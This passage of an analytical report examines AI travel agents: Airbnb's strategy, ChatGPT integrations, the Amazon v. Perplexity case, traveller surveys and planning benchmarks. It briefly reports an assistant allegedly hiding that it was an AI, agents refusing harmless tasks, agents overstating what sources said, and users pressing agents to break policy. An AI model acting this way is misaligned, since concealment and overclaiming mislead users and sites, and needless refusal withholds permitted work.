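The agent receives the price as data, so it doesn't have to find it on a page among offers and advertisements. MCP covers the exchange of requests and information but not payment, so companies have had to add other standards for that. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. Under this protocol, the seller still takes the payment and handles returns and complaints.

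Apps and protocols overlap, since OpenAI built ChatGPT's apps on MCP. A connection can also carry information about the traveller rather than things to buy. *My experience connecting Gondola to ChatGPT for personalized travel planning* (Genter, 2026) describes trying one that brings loyalty accounts, past trips and preferences into ChatGPT. This could give a general assistant some of the travel history that a booking site has.

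An app lets Airbnb design what the guest sees, including a home's photos, map and brand, while a plain protocol only returns data and leaves the presentation to the assistant. Using only a protocol would put Airbnb in the "data layer" role that Chesky wants to avoid.

| Route | Who takes the payment | Who serves the customer | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operates the website | The site, from a card the traveller has approved | The site | The site blocks agents or changes its pages |
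| App inside the assistant | Usually the travel company, on its own pages | The travel company | The assistant does not use the app |
| Agent protocol | Usually the seller | The seller | The seller does not connect |

An assistant's maker could also become the seller on any of these booking routes. If OpenAI sold the flight to Porto under its own agency licence, it would take the payment, and the traveller would turn to OpenAI if the airline cancelled. OpenAI would then need refund systems and human staff like those Airbnb already has.

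### OpenAI's retreat from checkout

OpenAI cut back its first attempt to sell inside ChatGPT. It launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). For some months, then, OpenAI put more effort into helping people choose products than into taking their orders, which resembles the "lead generation" that Chesky said he would welcome.

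Payment returned eight months later with the wallet. Instant Checkout required sellers to connect their shops to ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI says businesses can accept the wallet with the systems they already have. This spares sellers much of the work, but they still have to give agents access.

OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout weakens the claim that people who plan with an assistant will go on to buy there. This evidence is less relevant to travel, because Instant Checkout sold ordinary shop goods. Travel could be even harder to sell this way, since a booking needs dates, names and cancellation terms, and the price can change while the traveller decides. But OpenAI soon returned to payments, so it has not accepted being only a place to browse.

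### Booking.com and Expedia do both

The two largest online travel agencies have partnered with outside assistants while continuing to build their own. Both worked with OpenAI on apps for ChatGPT in October 2025, 林 reports. Expedia, one of the two, had also been among the first companies with a ChatGPT plugin, in March 2023. Both agencies are also among Google's partners for AI Mode.

Booking.com and Expedia have each announced an AI assistant for their own sites. Booking.com's AI Trip Planner, introduced in 2023, suggests destinations and places to stay in a conversation. Expedia's Romie, announced in 2024, was designed to join a group chat, help friends agree on a plan and respond to disruptions during the trip. Its group chat feature is close to what the six friends planning a trip to Valencia would need.

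Offering an app in ChatGPT makes more sense for Booking.com and Expedia than for Airbnb. If Booking.com stayed out, a traveller could easily book the same hotel room through Expedia. With the app, the travel company still handles the payment and keeps the customer's account. If assistants become a common way to plan trips, both companies will already be there, and if not, they will have lost little more than the cost of building the app.

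The Odessia deal makes one risk of this strategy easier to see. A travel company that supplies prices and rooms to ChatGPT makes it a better place to plan a trip, which could later help OpenAI sell travel itself. But OpenAI could also sell travel without Booking.com's help by sending Dots to hotels' own websites, so a large agency would not remove the threat by staying out of ChatGPT.

Skift's test shows that the apps could return real offers in July 2026, but that connecting an app did not guarantee it would be used. The test did not measure sales. We could judge whether the strategy pays only if Booking.com and Expedia disclosed how many paid stays began in an outside assistant, and how many of those guests went directly to the companies' own sites the next time.

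### Airbnb and ChatGPT a year later

Airbnb stayed out of ChatGPT's launch apps in October 2025 because Chesky first wanted ChatGPT to support Airbnb accounts, personalized results and messages to hosts. Messages matter more to Airbnb than to a hotel site because a host may have questions before accepting a guest, and the guest may need to ask about the stairs or how to get the key.

Skift's findings suggest he had a point. Nine months after the apps appeared, ChatGPT still had trouble using three well-known ones that the testers had connected. A company that had spent months building a careful integration would have gained little from it if the chatbot told guests the integration was unavailable.

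Some of the technical gaps have since narrowed. Dots can sign in to websites, and Gondola's connection can supply a traveller's history and preferences. An agent that already writes emails should also be able to message a host. Better software won't settle Chesky's other objection, that an assistant might present homes as a list sorted by price, because it concerns who controls how listings are displayed.

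There is little sign that Airbnb has joined. Сизов's November 2026 list of OpenAI's customers and partners in travel includes Booking.com, Expedia and KAYAK but not Airbnb, though the list only gives examples. Airbnb announced its own agent that same month, and Chesky argued then that general agents are unsuited to planning trips. A company preparing for a partnership would not usually say that, but his interest in protocols means one is still possible.

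### Can a website keep agents out?

If Airbnb does not join, travellers can still send an agent to its website. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an American case about shopping, concerns whether a site may refuse such an agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's request. Amazon sued, alleging that the assistant hid that it was an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service.

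In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Amazon would probably win under federal and state laws against hacking. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order.

The ruling depends on who was using Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, where its assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser then contacts Amazon as any browser would (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. It also found that a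 ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

That reasoning suits supporters of general-purpose agents, who also see the agent as the traveller's own tool. But the decision covers only the two hacking laws and is an early judgment of Amazon's chances, not a final verdict, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The result could be different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

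Dots may be such a case. A Dot works on its own virtual computer, presumably on servers that OpenAI controls, rather than through a browser on the traveller's laptop. If so, OpenAI could not rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. The law might therefore protect an agent that runs on someone's laptop but not one that runs in the cloud, even if both booked the same room for the same person.

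McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but thinks Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a footnote in which the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. He also raises the possibility that, if customers are the ones accessing the site, a company could in principle bring its claims against them.

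Amazon then asked all the judges of the Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how the assistant reached Amazon's site, it could reopen the central question.

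Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the agent. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, observes that these complaints are part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Sites don't need a court order to put a technical block in place, so they can shut out many agents while the law is still unsettled.

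The same thing has begun in travel. On 11 November United (2026), one of the largest American airlines, said it would bar unauthorised personal AI agents, whether they use its website and app or go through travel agencies and aggregators. It warned of exposed passwords, unintended purchases and lost air miles. It also argued that agents could break safety rules, because a human passenger must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances. That is a good reason to keep agents away from check-in, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't buy tickets.

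United's policy weakens the promise that an assistant can compare every seller. If the best flight to Porto were on United, a Dot might be unable to book it on the airline's site or through Expedia. The policy does allow for agents that United authorises, so it may be a way to bargain over terms. In that case, large sellers would choose which assistants could sell their seats, and travellers might need to know which airlines their assistant works with.

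Airbnb could cite its terms of service against bookings made by an assistant. In 2025, the terms prohibited users from using bots, scrapers or other automated means to collect data from the platform or otherwise interact with it. Airbnb probably wrote this with scrapers in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a Dot that fills in a booking form. A guest who sent one could be breaking the terms, and might risk a cancelled account as well as a failed booking. Airbnb would also have to consider that enforcing the rule would turn away someone who wanted to pay for a stay.

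Rules like United's could also shut out Airbnb's own agent if it tries to arrange flights.

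## Whether travellers want to hand over planning

Airbnb is designing its agent for people who like choosing a trip and want help with browsing. The makers of general-purpose agents expect many people to describe what they need and leave the work to software. Both could be right, since the same person may spend weeks choosing a honeymoon villa but want software to choose an airport hotel.

Airbnb's figures on maps, photos and reviews show that its users choose carefully, but not that they enjoy it. Le Monde Informatique attributes the figures to the company without reporting how many travellers they cover, or in which countries. A person may look through 30 photos of a flat for pleasure, or because their last rental had mould. A worried traveller might gladly let an agent check the photos if they trusted it.

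That worry is common. In a joint report released in September 2026, Skift Research and the consulting firm McKinsey found that 52% of travellers feel anxious about making the wrong booking decision, according to Webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (2026). Anxious travellers can still enjoy planning. The six friends, for example, might have fun comparing houses in Valencia and also dread paying €1,920 for the wrong one.

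Thompson (2026) writes in *The modern traveler has a new itinerary*, an article on the payments company Mastercard's site, that most people don't enjoy budgeting and booking, and that AI frees them for the parts of planning they do enjoy. The article gives no figure for this, so it may be Mastercard's own interpretation. It is still plausible, since few people like typing in passport numbers and plenty like choosing between a courtyard and a sea view. An agent could fill in the forms and let travellers choose the house. That would fit both Airbnb's and OpenAI's views of travellers.

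### How much people would let AI do

AI can suggest ideas for a trip, compare the options, book what the traveller has approved, or book without asking. Headlines often don't distinguish between these, although someone who welcomes suggestions may refuse to let software spend their money.

Skift Research and McKinsey asked travellers which parts of a trip they would let AI handle. Webindia123 reports that 71% are comfortable with AI generating ideas, and 67% with it narrowing down and comparing options. About half would let it book a flight or hotel for them, and 51% are comfortable with it handling a disruption. The article doesn't give the sample size, the countries or the exact questions, so the gap between 71% and 67% may mean nothing, but the drop to about half is harder to dismiss.

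The same survey found that 74% prefer to finalise bookings themselves. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a quarter of travellers are comfortable with AI booking for them but would rather do it themselves.

It is also unclear what "finalise" meant to respondents. The woman going to Porto might well think she finalised her booking when she approved her Dot's payment with a fingerprint. The 74% figure therefore doesn't show opposition to agents that stop for approval. Asked what would build trust in automated booking, 52% chose being able to review and change the details before confirmation, and only 14% said nothing would persuade them.

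The hotel software company Mews surveyed 3,250 travellers in eight countries in the summer of 2026. Augustin (2026), in *Nya studier avslöjar*, reports that 63% want AI to watch for drops in hotel prices. Fewer, 44%, would feel comfortable letting AI plan their holidays, according to Euronews' *Travellers use AI to check room rates, not for planning itineraries* (2026). That headline describes current use, but the 63% were saying what they would like AI to do. 44% is a large minority for something that few people have tried.

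Augustin notes that price watching also ranked first in a survey of 12,000 people in 14 countries by SiteMinder, another hotel technology company. This is awkward for Airbnb because an agent that searches only Airbnb's inventory could tell the friends that their beach house had become cheaper, but not that a similar one on Vrbo now cost less.

Estimates of how many people would let AI buy without asking vary widely. The Harris Poll surveyed more than 15,000 people in 11 countries for Mastercard, and Thompson reports that 33% would allow AI to spend up to $1,000 without approval. The share was 41% among solo travellers. *Booking.com Releases The Global AI Sentiment Report*, the company's announcement of its 2025 survey, reports that 12% of consumers are comfortable with AI making decisions independently.

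Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Mastercard's question included a spending limit, which caps the loss if the agent makes a mistake. Booking.com's result, as announced, has no such limit and isn't confined to travel, so some respondents may have been thinking of medical or legal decisions. Booking.com also ran its survey a year earlier.

The 12% figure doesn't mean that the other 88% refuse. Travelweek's *Raising the bar for what travellers expect* gives more detail for Canada, where 7% were comfortable with AI making independent decisions, 25% were unsure, and 19% were very uncomfortable and would not trust AI without human approval. About half of Canadians gave some other answer, presumably a milder one.

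| What the AI would do | Share of people | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest ideas | 71% comfortable | Webindia123 |
| Compare options | 67% comfortable | Webindia123 |
| Watch hotel prices | 63% want it | Augustin |
| Plan a holiday | 44% comfortable | Euronews |
| Book a flight or hotel, with or without approval | About half would allow it | Webindia123 |
| Spend up to $1,000 without approval | 33% would allow it | Thompson |
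| Make decisions independently, in travel or elsewhere | 12% comfortable | *Booking.com Releases The Global AI Sentiment Report* |

Travellers are less willing to use AI the more of the decision it takes over, both within the Skift and McKinsey survey and across the whole table. The rows come from different surveys, so the exact differences between them are unreliable. None of the figures separately measures willingness to let an AI book after the traveller approves. Most agents work this way today, and Airbnb's probably will at first.

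### Who answered, and who paid

The sponsors of these surveys all have something to sell. Mews and SiteMinder sell software to hotels, and McKinsey advises travel companies. Mastercard helped launch ChatGPT Wallet and earns money when people pay by card, so it benefits if they trust agents with their cards. In his foreword to *The Global AI Sentiment Report* (2025), Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking.com's parent company, predicts that coming AI search will make today's products "look primitive". Booking.com still published the unflattering 12% figure, which counts in its favour.

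Mindtrip, which makes an AI travel planner, and three partners surveyed 1,006 American adults in April 2026, all of whom had taken an overnight leisure trip in the past year or planned to take one. More than a third were comfortable with AI participating in booking, which *New research reveals travelers are two years ahead of the travel industry* presents as a sign of "growing readiness". The same result could have been reported as most travellers not yet being comfortable with it, which shows how a sponsor's interest can affect the presentation. "Participating" could also mean anything from filling in a name to paying.

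The results also depend on who took part. The travel research company Phocuswright surveyed 1,570 American leisure travellers between 8 and 17 February 2026, and included only people who had played an active part in planning and booking. That suits a study of how people plan, but it leaves out those who have already shown they will hand over a trip by letting a partner, parent or travel agent arrange everything. Phocuswright and Booking.com both ran their surveys online, which probably over-represents people who are at ease with technology.

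Booking.com's survey is the largest, with 37,325 people in 33 markets, but it dates from April and May 2025. The company was still using its figures a year later, when its regional director Nuno Guerreiro told a travel conference in Japan that the travellers most excited about AI were among the least willing to let it book, according to Hospitality Today's *AI excitement is highest in Asia* (2026). A company that chose its launch countries by enthusiasm for AI could therefore pick places where people are among the most reluctant to hand over a booking.

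### What travellers already do

In Phocuswright's *Majority of U.S. Travelers Now Use AI for Trips* (2026), 56% of respondents had used AI for at least one trip in the past 12 months, up from 43% in late 2025. Mindtrip found a similar 54% two months later. These figures include both people who asked ChatGPT for a good museum and people who planned a fortnight with it.

Phocuswright found that 64% of people who use AI for trips had used standalone AI platforms, a category that includes general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and 81% called these platforms the most useful place for AI trip planning. These findings count against Chesky's prediction that specialists will win, though specialists offered little competition in February 2026, when Airbnb's AI search was still in a small test.

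Only 8% of the people Phocuswright surveyed said that AI answers alone were enough, and 51% typically clicked through to the source websites. Phocuswright's Mike Coletta linked the 51% figure to AI answers in search engines, and attributed it to the high stakes of travel and people's need to verify. Some people may have clicked through because the AI couldn't take a booking, in which case the habit could fade once it can.

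Visits that begin in an AI tool look promising for travel sites. McKinsey's *Travel planning gets an AI upgrade* reports that visitors from generative AI had a 45% lower bounce rate (the share of people who leave after seeing one page). If 400 out of 1,000 ordinary visitors left after one page, only 220 out of 1,000 AI-referred visitors would, so 780 would stay instead of 600. If those who stayed were equally likely to book in both groups, the AI referrals would produce 30% more bookings per visit.

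That last condition may not hold, because some of the 780 could be checking whether the chatbot got the price right before they book elsewhere. Skift reports that AI is increasing discovery at Expedia but not yet conversion, the share of visits that end in a sale.

Conversion is also difficult to measure. Suppose the woman going to Porto asks ChatGPT for hotels, follows a link to one, closes the page and books a week later after searching for the hotel on Google. The hotel will probably credit Google with the sale, so its records would understate AI's role. They could also overstate it if she had already chosen the hotel and only asked ChatGPT for the link she used to book.

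AI search engines accounted for only 3.3% of the time American consumers spent looking for things online, according to data from the measurement company Comscore cited in EMARKETER's *Travel brands risk losing ground as AI transforms booking behavior*. The figure covers every subject, not just travel. Time spent is also a poor measure of how much people use AI, since a ten-minute conversation might replace two hours of browsing.

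The closest figure to actual delegation is from Skift Research and McKinsey, who found that 16% of travellers had used an AI tool to complete a booking, according to Webindia123. By comparison, 43% had booked directly with an airline or hotel and 42% had used an online travel agency. But the report came out in the month that Dots and Muse launched, and before ChatGPT Wallet existed, so most of the 16% can't have used Dots or Muse to buy a trip. They may have used an assistant on a booking site, or followed a chatbot's link and counted that as booking with AI.

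Evidence from the new agents will take longer to arrive. Muse's sign-ups don't show how many people buy trips with it, and ChatGPT Wallet had been available for only three weeks by early December. Even a full count of travel purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet would mostly reflect subscribers who like to try new things.

Airbnb users already let software act on trips they have booked. In the third quarter of 2026, Airbnb's support assistant resolved about 40% of reported problems without human help, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to Le Monde Informatique. This use doesn't necessarily reflect a preference, since a guest who can't find the key wants an answer and may take it from whatever the app offers first.

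The first people to use Airbnb's agent will probably be younger than its guests as a whole. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Raymond James found early adoption of the company's AI products strongest among younger travellers. Phocuswright's figures show the same pattern. 74% of millennials used AI for trips, compared with 27% of baby boomers, although the boomers' share had doubled in six months. If Airbnb announces in 2027 that guests love handing over their plans, that may not be true of its older guests.

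### Business trips and familiar places

A business traveller usually has fixed dates, a known destination and an employer who pays and may also limit the price and choose the airline. Planning such a trip offers little enjoyment and can waste an evening, so travellers probably want to delegate it more than they would a holiday. The evidence for this is poor, because Phocuswright and Mindtrip surveyed only leisure travellers, and Thompson gives the $1,000 result for solo travellers but not for business ones.

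If business travellers are the most eager to hand over planning, that would help general-purpose agents more than it would hurt Airbnb. Airbnb could lose most one-night business bookings and still keep the families and groups who fill its houses.

Whether travellers have visited a place before may affect their willingness to hand over planning as much as the purpose of the trip does. Someone who goes to the same Cornish village every August knows the beach, the car park and the house they liked last time. They could ask an agent to book the same week again for under £1,400 and check only the price. Airbnb's maps and photos are more useful on a first visit, but first-time visitors also know the least, and a nervous one might prefer a good recommendation to 300 listings.

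The agent can also use a traveller's past trips. Webindia123 quotes Evan Konwiser of the business travel company Amex GBT as saying that most AI tools "don't really know you yet". He thought an assistant that had learned from someone's past trips would be enormously useful. Airbnb's agent could offer the Cornish family an easy rebooking from the first day, but it would have almost no history to use for a couple who have always stayed in hotels.

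Surveys could test whether travellers want to hand over planning by asking about a particular trip. A question such as "Would you let AI book the hotel for your next work trip to Frankfurt?" is easier to answer honestly than one about travel in general, because one person may picture a honeymoon and another a conference.

### Asking about a product nobody has tried

People who answered these surveys had to imagine an agent like Airbnb's, without knowing how often it would make mistakes or whether the company would pay for them. Someone whom a chatbot once sent to a closed restaurant may have imagined a worse agent than Airbnb will release, while someone who has only seen advertisements may have imagined a better one.

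Opinions can also change with use. Webindia123 reports that Pat Nestor of the hotel company Hyatt compared agents to paying by card online, which worried many people at first but which few now think about. Early reluctance can disappear, as it did there, but online card payment succeeded, and people were also reluctant to use many products that then failed.

Some travellers may be reluctant to use an agent because they like choosing for themselves. A perfect record could win over people who fear mistakes, but it would not change these travellers' minds. Josef Starýchfojtů, the technology chief at Mews, argues that a company must first find out whether guests want a task done for them or want to take part in it. Even AI that works well can feel intrusive if the company gets this wrong, he told Augustin.

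Once its agent is running, Airbnb will be able to tell these travellers apart better than any survey can. It could offer one random group of guests a single recommended home and another group ten to choose from, then compare how many book, how many cancel and how many use the agent for their next trip. But the results would come from people who had opened Airbnb, many of whom like to browse, so they would be weak evidence about the woman in Chicago, who only wants a room near the church.

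## How reliably AI agents plan and book trips

Many travellers who hesitate to let software book for them worry about mistakes. Since 2024, several research teams have measured how often agents make them, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. In two demanding planning tests from 2026, the best agents produced a faultless trip in 35% of cases on one and 46% on the other, and most agents did far worse. Nobody outside Airbnb can test its planned agent yet, so the company's only public record with AI agents comes from customer support.

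### Why a whole trip is harder than one booking

Each choice in a trip limits the others. In the Porto example, the hotel is $30 cheaper than the flat for four nights. But if the woman could stay two more nights to take a cheaper flight home, the flat would be $10 cheaper, because its nightly rate is lower and she would pay the cleaning fee only once. An agent that had already chosen the hotel would have to compare the two again, check that the flat was free for the extra nights, and check that the new flight saved more than the $330 the longer stay would add to her bill.

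*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes time, location and budget as tightly coupled, so a small change in one can cause failures later in the plan. Prices also change, so an agent may buy a non-refundable flight and then find that no affordable rooms are left.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a trip takes 20 steps, such as finding a flight, reading its baggage rules and entering the passenger's name. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole trip right about 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to about 90%. A simple hotel booking with only five steps would succeed about 90% of the time even at 98% per step, so an agent that seems dependable for single bookings could still get about one 20-step trip in three wrong.

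This calculation assumes that nobody catches an error. If the agent or the traveller caught half of them in time, the effective success rate per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and about 82% of trips would be right. Asking for approval before payment helps only with errors the traveller can see. They would probably notice wrong dates on a payment page, but not that the museum planned for Monday is closed on Mondays.

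### Planning tests from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Xie and colleagues published TravelPlanner, the benchmark that most later ones build on. Agents had to search six travel databases and write a multi-day plan that satisfied both the user's requirements and common sense. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-4 Turbo met every constraint in only 0.6% of cases.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have made the tests harder. DeepPlanning, published in January 2026 by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English. The agent had nine tools for searching real data on Chinese cities and had to produce a minute-by-minute schedule with a full list of costs. The researchers added obstacles that the request did not mention, such as an attraction closed on the planned day. They then adjusted the data so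 that each task had exactly one best solution.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, with 35.0% of its plans fully correct. On the separate parts of the score, it averaged 88.5% across eight categories of feasibility, such as opening hours and correct costs, and met all of the user's personal requests in 83.3% of plans.

These figures allow a rough check of the assumption that errors are independent. If they were, about 31% of GPT-5.2's plans would be perfect (0.885⁸ × 0.833), close to the actual 35.0%. The same calculation gives 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but 22.7% of its plans were perfect. Its errors seem to cluster, with several in some plans and none in others. The 20-step calculation is therefore probably too pessimistic, though compounding errors still explain much of why models score well on the parts of a plan but poorly on the whole.

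In DeepPlanning, models did much better when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of plans fully right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 6.7%. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from reasoning in the one pair of models they could compare, but the two were different versions, so DeepPlanning is better evidence. Travel companies will have to weigh the accuracy gained from reasoning against the added time and cost.

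TREK, published in July, also counts a plan as a success only if every part of it is right. Qi and colleagues invented a consistent world of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 cities, and set 800 tasks in it. Of these, 533 had a solution and 267 were impossible because a flight or named place did not exist or the budget was too low. Ordinary code scored the plans. The researchers showed that a perfect score was possible by supplying an answer to each task that earned full marks.

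GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. Kimi K2.5 came second with 17.1%, the median of the 15 models was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova Pro produced no perfect plans.

GPT-5.6 invented no flights, hotels or other details in 94.9% of tasks, and it correctly explained why a trip was impossible in 97.0% of the impossible cases. Its main weakness was meeting needs that the traveller had only implied. A request might mention children or a disabled traveller without listing the facilities they require. A plan could then have the right dates and price but put a wheelchair user in an unsuitable hotel. Measured against the researchers' list of facilities for each kind of traveller, GPT-5.6 fully met these needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that included them.

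The test may understate what a good product could do with the same model. A human travel agent would ask the family whether they needed a cot, but agents in TREK had to submit a plan or refuse. They were also limited to 15 tool calls, compared with up to 400 in DeepPlanning. A trip through three cities could need 13 searches, four for flights and three in each city for a hotel, a car and attractions, leaving few calls to correct a bad choice. The researchers could not test Claude models, which were unavailable where they ran the experiment.

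Companies can also add software that checks the model's work. Qi and colleagues cite systems that pair a language model with a solver, a program that searches for a combination that meets every constraint. These systems did far better on TravelPlanner than the language model alone. Airbnb could use a solver to check prices and dates for its own homes, but it would need reliable flight data to do the same for a whole trip.

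The 0.6%, 35.0% and 46.2% come from different tests, so they don't measure a steady rate of improvement. The rise from 35.0% to 46.2% may partly reflect an easier test, because the models tested on both did worse on DeepPlanning. But both tests require more than TravelPlanner, and their best scores are still far above 0.6%. The models that Airbnb can rent for its launch in 2027 will also be newer than any tested here.

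### Changed plans and tired travellers

People rarely give an agent all their requirements at once. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 models in 153 conversations in which simulated users changed their minds or ran into problems such as bad weather. At each turn the agent had to decide whether to plan, ask a question or explain that no plan would work.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best plans overall. When conditions changed, it chose the right kind of response 90% of the time, but scored only 0.60 out of 1 for including the changes in the new plan and 0.77 for keeping what the user had asked for earlier. In the longest type of conversation, an ambiguous message at the third turn reduced its score for including changes to 0.41.

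Airbnb wants guests to refine a request without starting a new search, but the models had trouble with this. If a seventh friend joins the trip to Valencia, the agent has to find a larger home and still account for the three people who cannot pay more than €60 a night. If it finds a larger home but ignores that limit, the friends might not notice the mistake until they divide the bill.

Valid plans could also be exhausting. Chen and colleagues found problems with pace, such as too little rest or tight connections, in 99% of Gemini's valid plans, and signs of traveller fatigue in 97%. The fatigue figure should be treated with caution because the researchers used four language models to simulate how a traveller would feel, and people checked the reasoning in a sample of 50 cases. The fatigue test may be too strict, since nearly every plan failed, and scoring real holidays that people had enjoyed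 would help to check this. But Gemini also scored only 0.39 out of 1 on comfort and pace under fixed rules, so the evidence of a problem does not come entirely from simulated fatigue.

Asking a model to reconsider its travel plan may not make the plan better. *TravelEval* (2026) found that repeated reflection improved the arrangement of attractions but worsened the timing, with no overall gain. The models it tested also struggled to satisfy both firm requirements and personal preferences in the same plan.

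Most of these tests have one user who speaks for everybody. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) is an exception, with 650 tasks about planning for several people, and is the closest of these tests to the six friends' trip to Valencia. It ran each task three times on nine models and found that some, especially smaller ones, struggled to complete the tasks at all.

The main planning tests also leave out live prices. DeepPlanning, TREK and Trip+ use fixed data, so a room's price doesn't change between the agent's first search and its final plan. TREK gives each hotel a single nightly price for a room for two. An Airbnb home may have a cleaning fee, a minimum stay and a host who can turn the guest down, so an agent could do well on TREK but still choose poorly between homes.

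Taste is harder to score, because code can check whether a house has a courtyard but not whether guests will love it. Airbnb could learn more from how often guests accept the agent's suggestions and how they review the homes afterwards than from a higher benchmark score.

### Getting the same request right every time

Other researchers test whether agents can manage existing bookings. The best-known benchmark is tau-bench, which the customer service AI company Sierra published in 2024. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark's airline tasks. A simulated customer has a history, such as frequent flyer status, and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent can look up the customer's details and change the booking, but must follow the airline's policy.

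Sierra's researchers also introduced a measure of consistency. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. A company handling thousands of similar requests has to explain why one guest got a refund and another did not, so consistency matters more to it than it may to a traveller making a single change.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that the models it sampled succeeded on all five attempts at an average of 20.8% of the airline tasks. The figure rose to 40.0% on a corrected set of tasks, so flawed tasks had cut the measured rate of consistent success by about half.

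*J-tau* (October 2026) reports that the corrected benchmark still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one valid outcome, and that the benchmark's method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. Qi and colleagues cite an older top score of 46.0% on the airline tasks, which is therefore a poor guide to how well agents can change flights now.

Sierra and others have since extended the benchmark. One version added technical support for mobile phones, where the agent must guide the customer through some of the steps, and the next added banking and voice calls. *SEATauBench* (2026) also measures consistency by dividing an agent's rate of repeated success by its success rate on a single attempt. A ratio near 1 means an agent that can do a task will usually do it every time.

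Real customers can be more difficult than simulated ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that people will try to talk an agent into breaking company policy, and that an agent with a high score may still give in. On Airbnb, a guest might invent an emergency to get a refund the host's policy does not allow. If the agent agreed, the host or Airbnb would lose the money.

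### Booking on live websites

General-purpose agents often have to use websites that their makers do not control. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 real sites. The agents filled in forms and clicked through to the end, but the researchers' software blocked the final request to prevent unwanted orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks.

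Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in the travel category, at 30.8% each. The percentages are consistent with only 13 travel tasks, so each model probably succeeded on four of 13, which is too few tasks to rank the models for travel. Some failures had little to do with planning. Zhang and colleagues found that websites' bot defences often blocked the agents, and that some agents refused harmless tasks or stopped before the last step.

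*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) retested Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a web browser, and measured an average success rate of 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. Success rates ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on the travel site Booking.com, so a high average may be a poor guide to how well an agent works on the site a traveller wants to use.

Newer agents do better, at least on some kinds of online work. *EverydayBench* (November 2026) tested 23 agent configurations on 77 live-web tasks, and the best one passed 42 (54.55%). The tasks were not specifically about travel, and the researchers judged the finished work instead of checking for a booking. The best configurations lost points most often for claiming more than their cited pages supported. In travel, such an agent might describe a flat as ten minutes from the beach when the listing says ten minutes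 by car.

These results support part of Chesky's case for a specialist agent. Airbnb's agent will not have to get past Airbnb's own bot defences or guess which button confirms a booking. But general-purpose agents can avoid these problems on sites that offer them an app or an agent protocol.

### Airbnb's record in customer support

Airbnb's support assistant already works with real guests and bookings. The results the company has reported are easy to misread because the figures are not all shares of the same total.

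| Period | Reported result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 15% less need to contact a human agent | Users in the US |
| February 2026 | About a third handled without a human | Support tickets in North America |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 40% resolved without a human | Probably issues that began with the assistant |
| Second quarter, as reported in August | Nearly 45% resolved without a human | Issues that began with the assistant |
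| Second quarter, as reported in November | About a third resolved without a human | All issues |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% resolved without a human | All issues |

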